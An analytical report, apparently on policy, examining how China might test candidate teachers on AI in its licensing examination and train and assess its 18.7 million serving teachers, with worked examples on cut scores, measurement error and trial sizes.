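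Taiwan's rules for writing licensing questions show how a new subject can be added to an examination without giving it a separate paper. The groups that develop each subject's questions must include education policies and major issues at suitable times. The rules give gender equality, human rights and multicultural education as examples. The same method would suit AI, although the rules do not list it as an example.

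The mainland has a similar precedent. The national examination dates from the early 2010s, but the ethics module of Comprehensive Quality includes 2018 rules of conduct for teachers, so the ministry has evidently added a document to the syllabus before. It could add the 2025 AI guide in the same way, though the teacher AI literacy standard would be a better basis once it exists. Question writers could also use the pupils' framework that Xinhua reported in November, because teachers should at least know what their pupils are meant to learn.

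Candidates need much more notice than the ordinary timetable gives them. Inner Mongolia opened registration for the September test on 3 July, ten weeks before the exam. It would be reasonable to publish the new syllabus, with sample questions and mark schemes, at least a year before AI questions count towards results. During that year, the authority could include a few unscored trial questions.

The change would take several years to reach every applicant. Someone who passed Comprehensive Quality just before the change would have two years to finish the examination and three more to use the certificate, so they could apply for a licence nearly five years later without having answered a question about AI.

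### The pass rule

How many candidates learn about AI will depend partly on how the examination is scored. Suppose a paper has 100 marks, five of them for AI, and the pass mark is 60. If the examiners pool all the marks, a candidate who scores nothing on AI needs 60 of the other 95, or about 63 per cent. Anyone confident of scoring 65 per cent on the rest can therefore ignore AI.

If AI carried a larger share, say 20 marks, the same candidate would need 60 of the remaining 80, or 75 per cent. But those 20 marks would have to be taken from law, ethics, writing or something else that teachers also need.

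Shandong's examination for university teachers has a paper that combines professional ethics, education policy and law, university teaching and modern educational technology. The pass mark is 60 out of 100 for the whole paper, so a lecturer who did well on the other topics could presumably pass with a poor score on technology.

Requiring candidates to reach a minimum score on the AI questions as well as on the whole paper would prevent this, but more candidates would fail. If 700 of 1,000 candidates reached the overall pass mark and 90 per cent of those also reached the AI minimum, 630 would pass and 70 would fail only because of their AI scores.

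Some of those 70 would know too little about AI, but others would be unlucky, especially if the hurdle had only a few questions. The table compares two hurdles that each require half the answers to be right, assuming four options per question and independent answers.

| Hurdle | Fails a candidate who can answer 70% of such questions | Passes a candidate who guesses every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 right out of 4 | 8% | 26% |
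| 10 right out of 20 | 2% | 1% |

Four AI questions are far too few to justify a separate pass mark that could affect someone's career. The ministry would do better to count the AI marks toward the total score at first, and consider a separate pass mark only if it is willing to include around 20 questions or an equivalent set of tasks. Until then, it should not describe everyone who passes the exam as competent in AI.

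### Setting a cut score with the Angoff method

The cut score is the lowest score that counts as a pass. The regional notices do not explain how the ministry chooses it. A common way to set a cut score is the Angoff method, which the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971.

A panel of experienced teachers and trainers first agrees on what a candidate who is only just good enough to start teaching can do. For each question, every panel member then estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages. Panels often discuss their first estimates, look at results from a trial and then make a second set.

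Here is a small example with three judges and four questions. A real panel would usually have more of both.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove pupils' names before uploading results | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Replace an unsuitable chatbot activity | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Choose a way to check a suspicious quotation | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
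| Find a conclusion that the class's results do not support | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2.90 | 2.55 | 2.95 | 2.80 |

The cut score is 2.8 correct answers out of four, or 5.6 marks if each question is worth two. If the marks were pooled, the organisers would add 5.6 to the cut score for the other questions. If candidates had to pass these four questions separately, the organisers would have to round to a whole number of correct answers. Requiring three would fail about 35 per cent of candidates who can answer 70 per cent of such questions, while requiring two would pass about a quarter of those who guess.

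The method makes the panel's reasoning visible, but the result still depends on judgement. Judges A and C would set a higher line than judge B, and all three could be wrong about how hard a question is. Such errors are more likely with questions about AI, because few people have seen how new teachers perform on them. The panel also needs judges who know the level of school concerned. Judges who are enthusiastic about AI could easily imagine a "barely qualified" teacher who is better with AI than most teachers are.

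### Errors near the line

However carefully a panel chooses the cut score, some candidates will end up on the wrong side of it. A test score depends partly on which questions come up, who marks the answers and how the candidate feels that day. Testing specialists call the average a person would get over many equivalent tests the "true score". The standard error of measurement describes how far actual scores typically fall from it:

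standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation measures how much candidates' scores vary, and reliability runs from 0 to 1. In a hypothetical examination with a standard deviation of 12 points and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error is 12 × √(1 − 0.84), or 4.8 points.

A candidate whose true score is three points below the line needs a lucky error of at least three points to pass, which is 3 ÷ 4.8 = 0.625 standard errors. If errors follow the usual bell curve, that happens about 27 per cent of the time. A candidate whose true score is three points above the line has the same chance of failing. Someone ten points below passes only about 2 per cent of the time, so wrong results mainly affect people close to the line.

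The examination takes place twice a year, and resits can make up for a small lack of knowledge. A candidate whose knowledge puts them three points below the pass mark has a 27 per cent chance of passing each time, about a 46 per cent chance of passing at least once in two attempts, and about 60 per cent in three.

Requiring candidates to pass several papers makes competent ones more likely to fail. A secondary candidate whose true score is three points above the pass mark on all three papers has only about a 40 per cent chance of passing them all at the first attempt, assuming the errors are independent. A fourth paper of the same quality would reduce this to about 29 per cent. A separate AI paper could therefore keep out competent teachers who know enough about AI.

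A longer test would reduce the error but not remove it. Doubling the number of similar questions would raise reliability from 0.84 to about 0.91. With the same spread of scores, the candidate three points below the line would still pass about 20 per cent of the time. The authority could have a second person mark the written cases of candidates who fall just short, and let candidates keep credit for the parts they passed.

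Existing appeals would not catch most of these errors. The Jiangxi Provincial Department of Education (江西省教育厅) allows interview candidates to ask for a check within ten working days, but officials check only the candidates' details and the adding up of marks, and do not reconsider the examiners' judgement. An AI task with an untested mark scheme would need a better appeals process, at least in its first few years.

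### What "certification" may cover

The clause in item 5 covers certification as well as the examination. "Certification" could mean the official recognition that applicants need for a licence after they pass the examination. Local authorities already check applicants' Mandarin at this stage. The minimum in Chongqing's notice is level 2B, or 2A for teachers of Chinese.

The Mandarin requirement could be a model for AI. Each applicant could present a basic AI certificate, with a higher level required for computing teachers. This would keep the AI test out of the crowded examination timetable and let the ministry update it separately. But it would add another fee and another condition for a licence, and the change would probably require new rules as well as a policy notice.

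A second possible place for AI is the assessments that universities run for graduates who are exempt from the national examination. These combine a record of the student's performance during the course with a test of professional ability. Education departments must make sure that universities follow the national examination standards, so if the ministry wrote AI into those standards, exempt graduates should be assessed on it too. Universities might not notice if the ministry only added a few AI questions to the national papers.

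Leaving these graduates out would be hard to justify, since they will do the same jobs. However, not every trainee teacher is exempt. Inner Mongolia tells people who graduate from teacher-education courses in 2024 or later to take the national examination in line with national policy, and to ask their university whether they qualify for an exemption.

Certification might also extend to the periodic registration of serving teachers. Registration already requires training, and adding some on AI would be simple. A compulsory test would be a much bigger step, because it could threaten the jobs of teachers licensed under different rules.

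Finally, "certification" could mean a separate AI credential with no direct link to a licence. CSET's translation of the Chinese Ministry of Education's plan uses the word again in item 11, which says that AI learning communities should "carry out achievement certification". There it seems to mean recognising what people have learned or made. Schools could use such a credential when hiring, which might make it compulsory in practice without a national decision.

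"Certification" most naturally means some part of the licensing process here, because item 5 places it next to the qualification examination. The ministry should clarify the term before anyone sells certificates to worried candidates.

### Objections to examining teachers on AI

Many people will learn the answers by heart, as the present examination already encourages them to do. Test-preparation notes from 2020 for Comprehensive Quality give candidates for primary teaching a rhyme for remembering the requirements of "quality education", a policy meant to move schools away from teaching to the test. Candidates could memorise the six rules in the AI guide the same way.

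Answers to unfamiliar cases are harder to memorise, but preparation courses will soon offer templates for those too. A candidate might learn to write "check the facts, protect privacy, consider bias" in every answer. Mark schemes should give no credit for such a list unless the candidate connects it to something in the case. Some memorising is fine, since a teacher who has memorised the rule against uploading pupils' names is better than one who has never thought about it.

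The objection about cram courses is partly about money and time. Examination bodies do not run training, and the examination has no official textbook, so other organisations offer preparation courses. One university in Shanghai offers students from any department a two-credit elective on preparing for the primary version of Comprehensive Quality. An AI section would give such courses another topic to offer.

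But the courses already exist, and a small AI section is unlikely to make them much bigger. The ministry can reduce demand for them by putting many sample questions and explained answers online for free. It can also choose tasks that give candidates useful practice for work, such as finding mistakes in AI-generated lesson plans.

Questions that go out of date are a more serious problem. A question about what chatbots cannot do may have a different answer by the time candidates sit the paper. In the interview, where a computer draws questions from a bank, an outdated question could stay in use for years unless someone removes it. Questions on privacy, checking sources and responsibility for pupils should stay valid longer than questions on products or technical limits. Every AI question should have a review date, and the authority should drop any question whose answer depends on which model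 a candidate has used.

Access to AI is unequal as well. By the end of 2025, 87.7 per cent of Beijing's schools were using AI, according to 果 and 金. A student teacher there will probably see more of it than one in a poor rural county. Printed tasks reduce this advantage because nobody needs a paid account or a fast connection to take them, but candidates who have practised with AI will still find its mistakes easier to recognise. Trial questions would let the authority compare results by region, age and type of university before the marks count. A large gap between groups on a question, among candidates with similar scores on the rest of the paper, would be a good reason to review that question.

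These objections apply most to a large, compulsory section of multiple-choice questions, and much less to one or two good cases with pooled marks. Using cases would test less, but it would also do less damage if the first questions turned out to be poor.

### Evidence on licensing tests

The case for examining new teachers on AI depends on licensing tests being able to identify people who will teach well, which research from the United States supports only modestly. Dan Goldhaber's *Everyone's Doing It, but What Does Teacher Testing Tell Us about Teacher Effectiveness?* (2007) linked teachers in North Carolina to their pupils' results and found that higher scores on some licensing tests were associated with better results. But the tests also let in some ineffective teachers and would have kept out some effective ones.

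In *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (2008), Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan compared American states with and without compulsory teacher tests. Testing was associated with higher teacher pay, but not with better-qualified teachers as measured by educational background. One explanation is that a test also discourages good candidates who have other choices. However, educational background is a rough measure of quality, and neither study involved AI or the Chinese examination.

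No known study links scores on China's qualification examination to later teaching, and there can be no such evidence yet for the AI questions, which do not exist. The ministry could collect this evidence by comparing new teachers' scores on the AI questions with how they check and use AI materials a year or two later. The comparison would leave out people who failed and never taught, which usually makes a test look less useful than it is.

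China has little foreign experience to draw on for now, because as of December 2026 there was no clear example of a country that tests every new teacher on AI before granting a licence. Individual universities or regions may do so, and some national exams may include an occasional question on AI. If China introduces a compulsory AI section soon, it may well have to produce the first large body of evidence on whether such a test works.

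## Training student teachers and serving teachers

Teachers take the licensing examination only when they enter the profession, so the ministry is relying on training to reach the 18.70 million full-time teachers China already has. It also wants universities to change the courses that student teachers take before the examination.

### Courses for student teachers

The action plan's instruction to put AI into teacher-education courses followed a 2025 ministry notice that had already told universities to make digital education compulsory for student teachers and give more weight to AI, as 黎 (2026) recounts in *如何培养智能时代的“大先生”*. The reform that Wang Lei announced in September 2026 is broader. According to 程, courses are to do more to develop trainees' ethics, digital and scientific literacy, knowledge of the humanities, creative thinking and ability to work across subjects. New recruits will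 also train for a period at stronger schools.

None of these statements sets a number of hours for AI, so each university has to decide how much to teach and what to drop. East China Normal University's 2024 plan for AI in undergraduate teaching, *人工智能赋能本科教育教学全过程工作方案*, called for cutting and converting 20 per cent of class hours to make room for AI-based changes to courses.

In autumn 2026, Beijing Normal University opened China's first undergraduate degree in AI education. 林 (2026) describes the opening class in *“人工智能教育”学什么？怎么学？*. The degree prepares specialists to teach AI in schools and help bring it into other subjects. Students take courses in lesson design, mathematics, machine learning and deep learning (the method behind today's language models), along with courses that combine technology and education.

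The first class, an introduction to AI education, lasted three periods. The lecturer, Lu Yu, began with national policy and why schools need AI teachers, then discussed what the students already knew, and ended with what AI is and where people use it. One student asked whether they would be teaching AI to pupils or using it to help them teach. Lu said they would do both.

Students work on a single project throughout the term, which serves as their final assignment. Each student designs an AI lesson for one level of school, with the lesson plan, slides and practical tools a teacher would need. The task is realistic. A primary school teacher from a herding area of Qinghai, who sat in on the class, told 林 that he was already doing the same thing in his job. However, an AI system could produce most of the materials, so the lecturers would learn more about the students by also asking them to teach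 part of the lesson and explain their choices.

The first students should graduate in 2030, the plan's target year for deeply integrating AI and education. Schools will need specialists sooner. Yunnan's provincial plan, for example, requires one AI lesson a week in years 4 and 7 and at least eight lessons a year in other year groups, according to *云南将定向培养人工智能通识教育师资* (李, 2026). To fill the gap, the province intends to retrain teachers from other posts, recruit new ones and hire part-time staff from universities and technology companies.

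Most student teachers will not become AI specialists, and the courses at South China Normal University in Guangzhou better show what they might study. In 2022 the university led a survey of 14,453 student teachers at ten institutions in Guangdong. 吴 and 刘 (2026) report in *华南师范大学：“新师范”育数智时代“未来之师”* that a dean at the university concluded many were poor at finding information and selecting teaching materials. Many of the university's first-year students now take a compulsory introduction to AI, and many departments offer optional second- and third-year courses on AI in their own subjects. Students who want more can take a one-year "micro-major" of six courses, in which they work on projects with students from other departments.

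The university also has more than 40 practice classrooms where software records a trainee's voice, writing on the board and interaction with the class, then produces a report on the lesson. One student told the reporters that it shows her what she could do better. This practice probably helps with nerves and delivery, but judging AI output is a different skill. A trainee who simply follows the report may even get into the habit of accepting an AI system's assessments of her teaching.

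Staffing will probably hold these reforms back more than course design. 黎, a researcher at Central China Normal University, writes that many lecturers who train subject teachers have no background in AI, while computing lecturers do not know schools well. Several universities therefore pair a lecturer with an experienced schoolteacher. Some universities also award certificates in skills such as designing lessons with AI or analysing educational data. Some regions are exploring ways to link AI literacy to the qualification examination.

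### The programme launched in October

The ministry had already held two AI courses for education officials, headteachers and teachers in 2025, with nearly 600,000 attendances in total, according to a Shanghai Normal University newsletter, *教师教育专题信息* (2025). Even if each attendance had been by a different teacher, the courses would have reached only about 3 per cent of the workforce. The 2026 summer programme on the national education platform included lessons on the history of AI and how to teach it, as People's Daily (2026) reported in *人工智能进课堂，如何学得更好*.

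Full-coverage training began on 10 October and combines online study with organised courses. The online part is a new AI section in the national platform's teacher development centre. According to Zhang Weichun of the China Association for Educational Technology, cited in *让AI成为教师教学的“好助手”* (杨, 2026), one group of courses covers ideas about AI and another covers ethics and safety. The practical courses cover writing prompts, using and building tools, working with the platform's own AI functions and applying AI in class.

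The centre offers working tools as well as lessons. According to 周 and 李, a teacher can describe what a lesson needs, receive a task sheet for pupils, and then add a display showing who has understood the topic. Teachers can therefore practise with tools they will use the next day.

The ministry opened the programme with a demonstration in Beijing, which local education departments followed from other sites. Teachers, headteachers and directors of local education bureaus showed how they used AI to prepare lessons, teach, assess pupils, reflect on their teaching and manage schools. 周 and 郝 describe a path from learning about AI to using it and then creating with it. Most teachers could probably stop at the second stage without harming their pupils.

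In-person training will begin with demonstration courses run by the ministry under the National Training Plan (国培计划), the central government's existing programme for training schoolteachers. Provinces, cities, counties and schools will then train everyone else. Wang said these courses would use real classroom situations to explain what AI is, what it can do and what its limits are, as 曾 (2026) reported in *官方将启动教师人工智能素养全覆盖培训*. The ministry's account of the launch, *人工智能赋能教师发展现场会举行* (2026), does not specify a minimum number of hours, a finishing date or a final test.

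The ministry also plans to develop 10,000 AI literacy "pioneers". State radio described this scheme only as a new model of training that combines learning with use, so it is not certain that the pioneers will train other people. If they do, each would have to reach 1,870 teachers:

18,700,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,870

A pioneer who ran one workshop a week for 30 people would need 63 weeks of term time, or more than a year and a half, to reach 1,870 teachers. Giving each teacher one hour of individual help would take 1,870 hours, or about 47 full-time weeks. Most pioneers will presumably also have their own classes to teach.

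The numbers become manageable if the people the pioneers train go on to train others. If one pioneer trained 43 colleagues and each of them trained 43 more, 1,892 people would be trained. But nearly all of them would learn from someone who had only recently taken the course. Yunnan plans its own group of about 100 provincial "backbone" teachers and 50 leading headteachers, which will help, though a province needs far more trainers than that.

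### Measuring success

At the October launch, the ministry told local authorities and schools to judge the training by whether teachers have solved practical problems, whether lessons have improved, and whether pupils get support that better fits their needs. These criteria are much better than attendance but harder to measure, and the ministry has not said what data it will collect. The table compares figures that would be easy to collect with evidence that would show whether each criterion has been met.

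| Aim | Easy to collect | More informative |
|---|---|---|
| Solving practical problems | A satisfaction survey | A task that the teacher chooses before training, with its time and quality recorded then and a term later |
| Changing lessons | The number of lessons that used AI | Observations by people who do not know which teachers have had the training |
| Supporting pupils | The number of personalised study plans | A comparison of pupils' mistakes with the help they received, and a short retest some weeks later |

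The time recorded for a task has to include checking the AI's work. A teacher who generates a worksheet in one minute and spends 20 minutes correcting it may have gained nothing. Observers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an improvement, because using more AI can make a lesson worse.

Zhang gave Yang an example from a year 9 mathematics lesson on folding a circle. The teacher first gave pupils a few minutes to work out on paper how a point would move. Zhang argued that starting with an AI animation would have taken away the most valuable part of the lesson. An observer who scored the lesson by counting uses of technology would have given no credit for those minutes.

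A comparison group is also necessary because teachers are learning about AI anyway, from colleagues and by trying it themselves. The ministry can't train everyone at once, so a province could choose by lottery which schools start this term and which start next year. The difference between the two groups at the end of the year would be a fair estimate of the training's effect.

Such a trial would not have to be very large. Suppose the ministry wanted to detect an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations in observers' ratings of lessons, which is a modest but useful gain. For the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of teachers in each group is:

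2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

Teachers in the same school tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With five teachers per school and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues, the number of teachers needed in each group rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4, to 549. Each group would then need 110 schools, and a single large province could easily provide the total of 220.

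### Studies of training

No known trial has tested whether AI training changes what Chinese teachers do in class. Most of the evidence published so far comes from people who took the courses. In *AI时代，教师如何做好技术驾驭者* (China Education Daily, 2026), a mathematics teacher in Shenzhen says that an intensive district programme taught her to build her own AI agents and greatly improved her teaching. Her account is good evidence that she gained confidence, and probably skill, but it can't show whether her pupils learned more or whether other teachers on the course gained as much.

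The evidence on the National Training Plan itself is stronger, and it is discouraging. In *Does Teacher Training Actually Work?* (2019), Prashant Loyalka, Anna Popova and colleagues randomly assigned lower secondary mathematics teachers to the programme's training, the training with follow-up, the training with a test of what they had learned, or no training. After a year, none of the three versions had improved results for teachers or their pupils, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large undetected benefit unlikely. Teachers found the content too theoretical and the delivery too passive.

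That study examined ordinary mathematics training before chatbots existed. AI courses may do better because teachers can use a new tool straight away. But the ministry is delivering its AI training through the same programme, so it should assume the old problems will return unless the new courses are very different. Even the versions with follow-up and a test failed, so adding an online quiz at the end is unlikely to be enough.

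Coaching has a better record. Matthew Kraft, David Blazar and Dylan Hogan combined 60 studies in *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (2018) and found that, on average, coaching improved teaching by 0.49 standard deviations and pupils' achievement by 0.18. A gain of 0.18 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Most of the evidence came from literacy teaching in the United States, and larger programmes had only a fraction of the effect of smaller ones.

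Mo Weihong, who teaches morality and law at a primary school in Xiangtan, Hunan, already works in roughly this way. She takes her laptop to nearby schools and helps colleagues set up an AI assistant, according to 杨. Each teacher produces something usable during the session, and she gives no lectures. She has trained several groups in a term. The method is promising, but the arithmetic for the 10,000 pioneers shows how hard it would be to offer it to everyone.

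The best evidence that a little guidance on AI can change working habits comes from a randomised trial in England. *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (National Foundation for Educational Research, 2024) reports the results for 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools. One group received ChatGPT with a guide to using it, while the other agreed not to use generative AI. The first group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing lessons and materials for the classes in the study, 31 per cent less than the second group's 81.5 minutes. A panel that did not know who had made the materials found no difference in quality.

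This trial measured teachers' practice rather than their confidence, but it covered only one part of that practice and did not measure pupils' learning. It also tested ChatGPT and the guide together, and teachers might have saved just as much time with ChatGPT alone.

### How many teachers use AI

Surveys suggest that most Chinese teachers are already willing to try AI. The ministry's centre for educational technology surveyed 86,000 teachers for a 2026 report on generative AI. According to China Education Daily, 96.1 per cent of teachers were learning about and trying more AI tools, 92.3 per cent had used AI in their classroom teaching, and 69.4 per cent clearly understood how their role was changing.

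These figures need some caution because teachers who answer a survey by a ministry body know which answer the ministry hopes for, and "brought AI into teaching" could mean using it every day or only once. The same newspaper article says that use is mostly shallow. That is consistent with the figures if nearly everyone has made a picture or a worksheet with AI but few have thought carefully about when it helps pupils learn.

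The results also suggest that the share of teachers who use AI would be a poor target for the training, because it is already 92.3 per cent and could rise by less than eight percentage points. Training time would be better spent on how to check AI output and when not to use AI.

Liu Jia, a professor at Yangzhou University who studies and trains schoolteachers, told 杨 that teachers most readily accept AI for marking homework and analysing results, which saves them work. Training becomes harder when it moves on to interactive learning or several AI agents working together. Liu suggests encouraging younger teachers to explore these uses, while first showing longer-serving teachers that AI can reduce their preparation work. However, age is only a rough guide, and a short task at the start of the course would group teachers more accurately.

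### Rural schools

The headline figures from the 2026 survey do not separate rural and urban teachers, so they cannot show the size of the gap between them. The ministry should publish results by county and type of school, including how often teachers have a working internet connection and a suitable device in the classroom.

Rural teachers may have more to gain from AI because they have fewer materials and colleagues to draw on. Luo Chen teaches Chinese at a township primary school in Guizhou. The model essays on local customs in her teaching guides described scenes her pupils had never experienced. She now asks an AI system for material about village markets, New Year visits and prayers for the harvest, and she told China Education Daily that her pupils take part more and their results have improved. This is one school with no comparison group, but the problem she describes must be common.

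The Chinese Ministry of Education's plan supports the use of intelligent technology in rural schools and in central and western China, and asks them to use national platforms for AI lessons. A free national course removes one barrier, but teachers still need time to take it. In a small school where one person teaches several subjects, a two-day workshop in the county town may leave a class without a teacher. Counties could send trainers to the schools, as Mo does around Xiangtan, or pay for substitute teachers. Otherwise, teachers in the schools with the fewest staff are likely to do most of their training online, alone and in the evening.

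### Workload and other objections

An older teacher told Yang that having to learn AI from scratch was too much trouble. The complaint is reasonable, since training takes time before it saves any. The usual reply is that AI will soon save more time than it takes to learn. Nie Xiaolin, a co-founder of the technology company iFlytek, said that in trials the company's assistant for teachers improved the efficiency of lesson preparation by more than 60 per cent, cut routine administration by 60 to 80 per cent and saved each teacher four to seven hours a week, according to Xinhua's *China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models* (2026).

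These are the seller's own numbers, and the report does not describe how the company measured them. The 60 per cent gain is plausible if "efficiency" means work done per hour, because it would then reduce preparation time by 37.5 per cent, which is not far from the English result. The total is much harder to compare because the English teachers' saving of about 25 minutes a week covered preparation for only some of their classes and no administration.

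The difference matters to a teacher deciding whether a course is worth taking. If a ten-hour course saved four hours a week, the teacher would recover the time spent on it in two and a half weeks. At 25 minutes a week, that would take 24 weeks, more than half a school year. Schools may also fill any time saved with new duties, such as the extra AI lessons that provinces now require.

In November 2025 the ministry issued eight measures to reduce teachers' non-teaching work, including limits on documents, inspections and outside tasks in schools. The Shanghai newsletter's summary of the measures does not mention training. The fairest approach would be to count AI courses towards the training that teachers must already complete for registration, and to remove something else from the required training.

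Another teacher feared that following AI's standardised suggestions would take the style and life out of their lessons. This worry has some support. Dou Wentao, who teaches at Beijing National Day School, asked groups of pupils to plan a study trip with AI, and several produced almost the same plan. He concluded that the less people think for themselves, the more alike AI's answers become. After he made pupils draw a mind map and prepare a first proposal before using AI, their plans became much more varied.

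The same order of work can help teachers. Jin Wenyang, a physics teacher in Tianjin, advises colleagues to outline a lesson themselves and then ask AI to improve the details. When a general chatbot gave Mo plans that did not suit her school, she started by giving it her old lesson plans and the school's requirements. Both methods keep more of the teacher's style, but they take up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

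Some teachers fear losing their skills or being left behind. Wang tells them that technology is their wings, not their rival. That may reassure them, but it does not address the loss of skills, which can fade without use. Jin gives more practical advice, suggesting that teachers set some questions, write some reflections and work on the blackboard without AI, and treat difficulty in planning a lesson alone as a warning sign. Liu adds that schools should assess how well teachers guide and care for individual pupils rather than how often they use AI. Rewarding frequent use would encourage the dependence these teachers worry about.

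Shandong permits teachers to use AI as an aid but forbids it from directly replacing their preparation and teaching. When Shandong and a district of Wuhan issued their rules on AI, however, some social media accounts claimed that the rules banned teachers from using it to prepare lessons. Training courses should explain the local rules early, because a careful teacher who believes this claim may avoid AI altogether.

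### How cascade training fails

In cascade training, experts train one group, which trains a larger group, and so on until the course reaches every school. It is cheap and fast, and the ministry has few alternatives with so many teachers to reach. But each group may pass on less than it received. If 80 per cent of the useful content survived each step from the national course to province, city, county and school, only 41 per cent would be left at the end (0.8⁴ = 0.41). The true rate is unknown, but even at 90 per cent, about a third would be lost.

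A trial in Uganda shows how serious the loss can be. *Making the Grade* (Kerwin and Thornton, 2021) compared two versions of a programme for teaching children to read and write in their own language. The full version raised reading scores by 0.64 standard deviations. A cheaper version, delivered through a cascade of government staff, produced no statistically significant gain in reading, and some writing results got worse. The cheaper version also provided fewer materials and less support, so the cascade may not explain the whole difference.

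China's online courses offer some protection against uneven local training, because a teacher in a remote county can watch the same lesson as one in Beijing. But a video cannot give teachers practice with someone who notices their mistakes. That practice depends on the local trainer, and it is the easiest part of the training to cut when time is short.

Comparing courses at each level can show where training content has thinned. A 2025 online course for teachers in eastern Guangdong, *2025年粤东生成式人工智能培训网络研修课程*, has six modules: preparing materials, classroom activities, projects across subjects, managing a class, using the national platform, and writing papers about lessons. None of the titles mentions checking AI output or protecting pupils' data. The lecturer may well cover both, but a local trainer who had to shorten the course could easily leave them out. Counties could also give a sample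 of teachers the same short task used in national training and look for a drop in quality.

Completion figures can hide how much training teachers received. Fengxian district in Shanghai has extended AI training to all of its more than 6,000 teachers, according to China Education Daily, but "trained" could mean anything from one lecture to months of coaching. National officials will face the same problem on a larger scale, since the platform can easily count who has opened a course. If a county's ranking depends on that number, teachers will soon play the videos in the background while they mark homework.

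Courses can also turn into product demonstrations. In January 2025, South China Normal University led an online session on an AI platform for a group of universities. Its report on the event, *数智化应用助力教育强国 AI赋能教师教育新篇章* (2025), lists learning the platform's main functions and operating it quickly among the chief aims, and records more than 1,400 attendances. Teachers do need to know how to operate a product, but this knowledge becomes outdated when the product changes and gives them little help in deciding whether a class needs it.

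Companies have an interest in this kind of training. Tencent, a government research institute, an equipment industry association and Beijing Normal University founded a national scheme to train teachers to use AI. One of the main speakers at its launch in September 2026 was a product specialist for WorkBuddy, a Tencent AI agent, as 梁 (2026) reported in *大中小学教师人工智能应用实训先锋计划启动*. ByteDance's charitable foundation is paying for another scheme, with pilots in Beijing, Jiangsu and Hunan guided by the ministry's department for teachers.

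Company money and expertise can make courses better and cheaper, and neither scheme is necessarily biased. A sensible safeguard would be for teachers to do each exercise with tools from at least two companies, and for someone with no stake in those companies to write the course.

Trainers can run a session on AI without using any product, as Ge Liya did in Xingtai, Hebei. Ge, who runs the information centre of a district education bureau, asked teachers to close their eyes, go through a lesson in their minds and look for a difficulty that AI might solve. An art teacher suggested having AI play Leonardo da Vinci to help pupils who struggled to describe a painting. Ge asked what could go wrong, and the teacher realised that AI might do the describing for the pupils. Ge then proposed that pupils describe a picture to an AI system and revise their description until the image it produced matched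 what they meant.

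## Assessing the AI literacy of serving teachers

A county needs to know what its teachers can already do before it can match training to them. Item 5 therefore calls for large-scale assessment set in realistic situations, with tools graded by difficulty. As of December 2026, no province or city was known to have published results from an assessment that meets all these criteria, though several organisations have built parts of one.

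### What the plan describes

A realistic assessment gives teachers a problem from their ordinary work. Suppose an AI system has marked 32 pupils' homework on fractions and sorted the class into three ability groups. At the easiest level, the teacher compares four marked answers with the pupils' working and finds the one where the system rejected a correct but unusual method. At the next level, the teacher decides whether the groups make sense. One pupil in the lowest group was ill and left half the questions blank, and the system counted the blanks as mistakes. At the hardest level, the teacher plans the next lesson and writes to a parent who wants to know why their child is in the lowest group.

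The second level tests what Liu Jia of Yangzhou University considers the mark of high AI literacy. Liu told Yang that a highly AI-literate teacher asks whether the data reflect pupils' real situation and whether a label hides a child's potential.

Graded tools could start every teacher at the middle level and then move them up or down, so beginners would skip the hardest tasks and experts the easiest. The boundaries between levels depend on the teacher AI literacy standard. Until the ministry publishes it, two counties could place the same teacher at different levels.

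The main difficulty in large-scale testing is marking. Software can easily score the first task, but someone has to read the lesson plan and the letter. If reading both took ten minutes per teacher, marking the work of China's 18.70 million full-time teachers would take 3.1 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,950 people.

A county can set the long task for only a random sample of its teachers. In a county with 3,000 teachers, a sample of about 340 would be enough to estimate the share who reach the basic level to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The other 2,660 teachers would still not know which course to take, so the county could also give everyone a short, machine-marked test. Comparing the sample's results on both would show whether the short test identifies the right people.

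### Assessments so far

The largest assessment covered 530,000 primary and secondary teachers in 19 provincial-level regions. Zou (2026), in *More educators embrace AI as a teaching aid*, reports that 14.77 per cent used AI tools every day and only 3.41 per cent had never used them. About a third used AI for simple help, another third used it for particular parts of a lesson, and fewer than 20 per cent used it throughout their teaching. Urban and rural teachers differed by less than five percentage points on 13 indicators.

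The organisers call this an assessment of digital literacy, but the published findings cover teachers' habits and opinions and are presumably self-reported. They do not show whether a teacher can find a mistake in an AI-generated worksheet. The small gap between urban and rural teachers is therefore an encouraging sign of similar access and willingness, but much weaker evidence of similar skill.

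In a China National Academy of Educational Sciences survey of more than 40,000 teachers in 11 provinces, technical knowledge and skills were the weakest part of teachers' digital literacy, according to 黄郭 (2026) in *让数字技术真正为教师所用*.

Local schemes are at an earlier stage. In May, Futian district in Shenzhen was developing a framework for teachers' AI literacy with 43 observation points. Jinniu district in Chengdu assesses teachers' behaviour against 126 indicators, but these cover teaching in general. The district aims to stop judging teachers by a single score.

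The closest match to the plan is a pair of tools for teachers that Shanghai Open University and a UNESCO institute released in Shanghai in October. *助力教师AI能力建设和智能教育工具构建，多项成果集中发布* (江, 2026) describes one as an online self-rating in several languages that identifies gaps and helps teachers plan their development. The other assesses teachers through a conversation and reports on several dimensions of their AI literacy. Unlike a questionnaire, a conversation allows follow-up questions when an answer is vague, but it may also favour teachers who are better at talking about their work than doing it. The announcement gives no trial results for either tool.

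### Self-rating questionnaires

In a self-rating questionnaire, teachers say how far they agree with statements such as "I know what AI can do and what it cannot do yet." Most research on teachers' AI literacy relies on these questionnaires because they take a few minutes and cost almost nothing to score.

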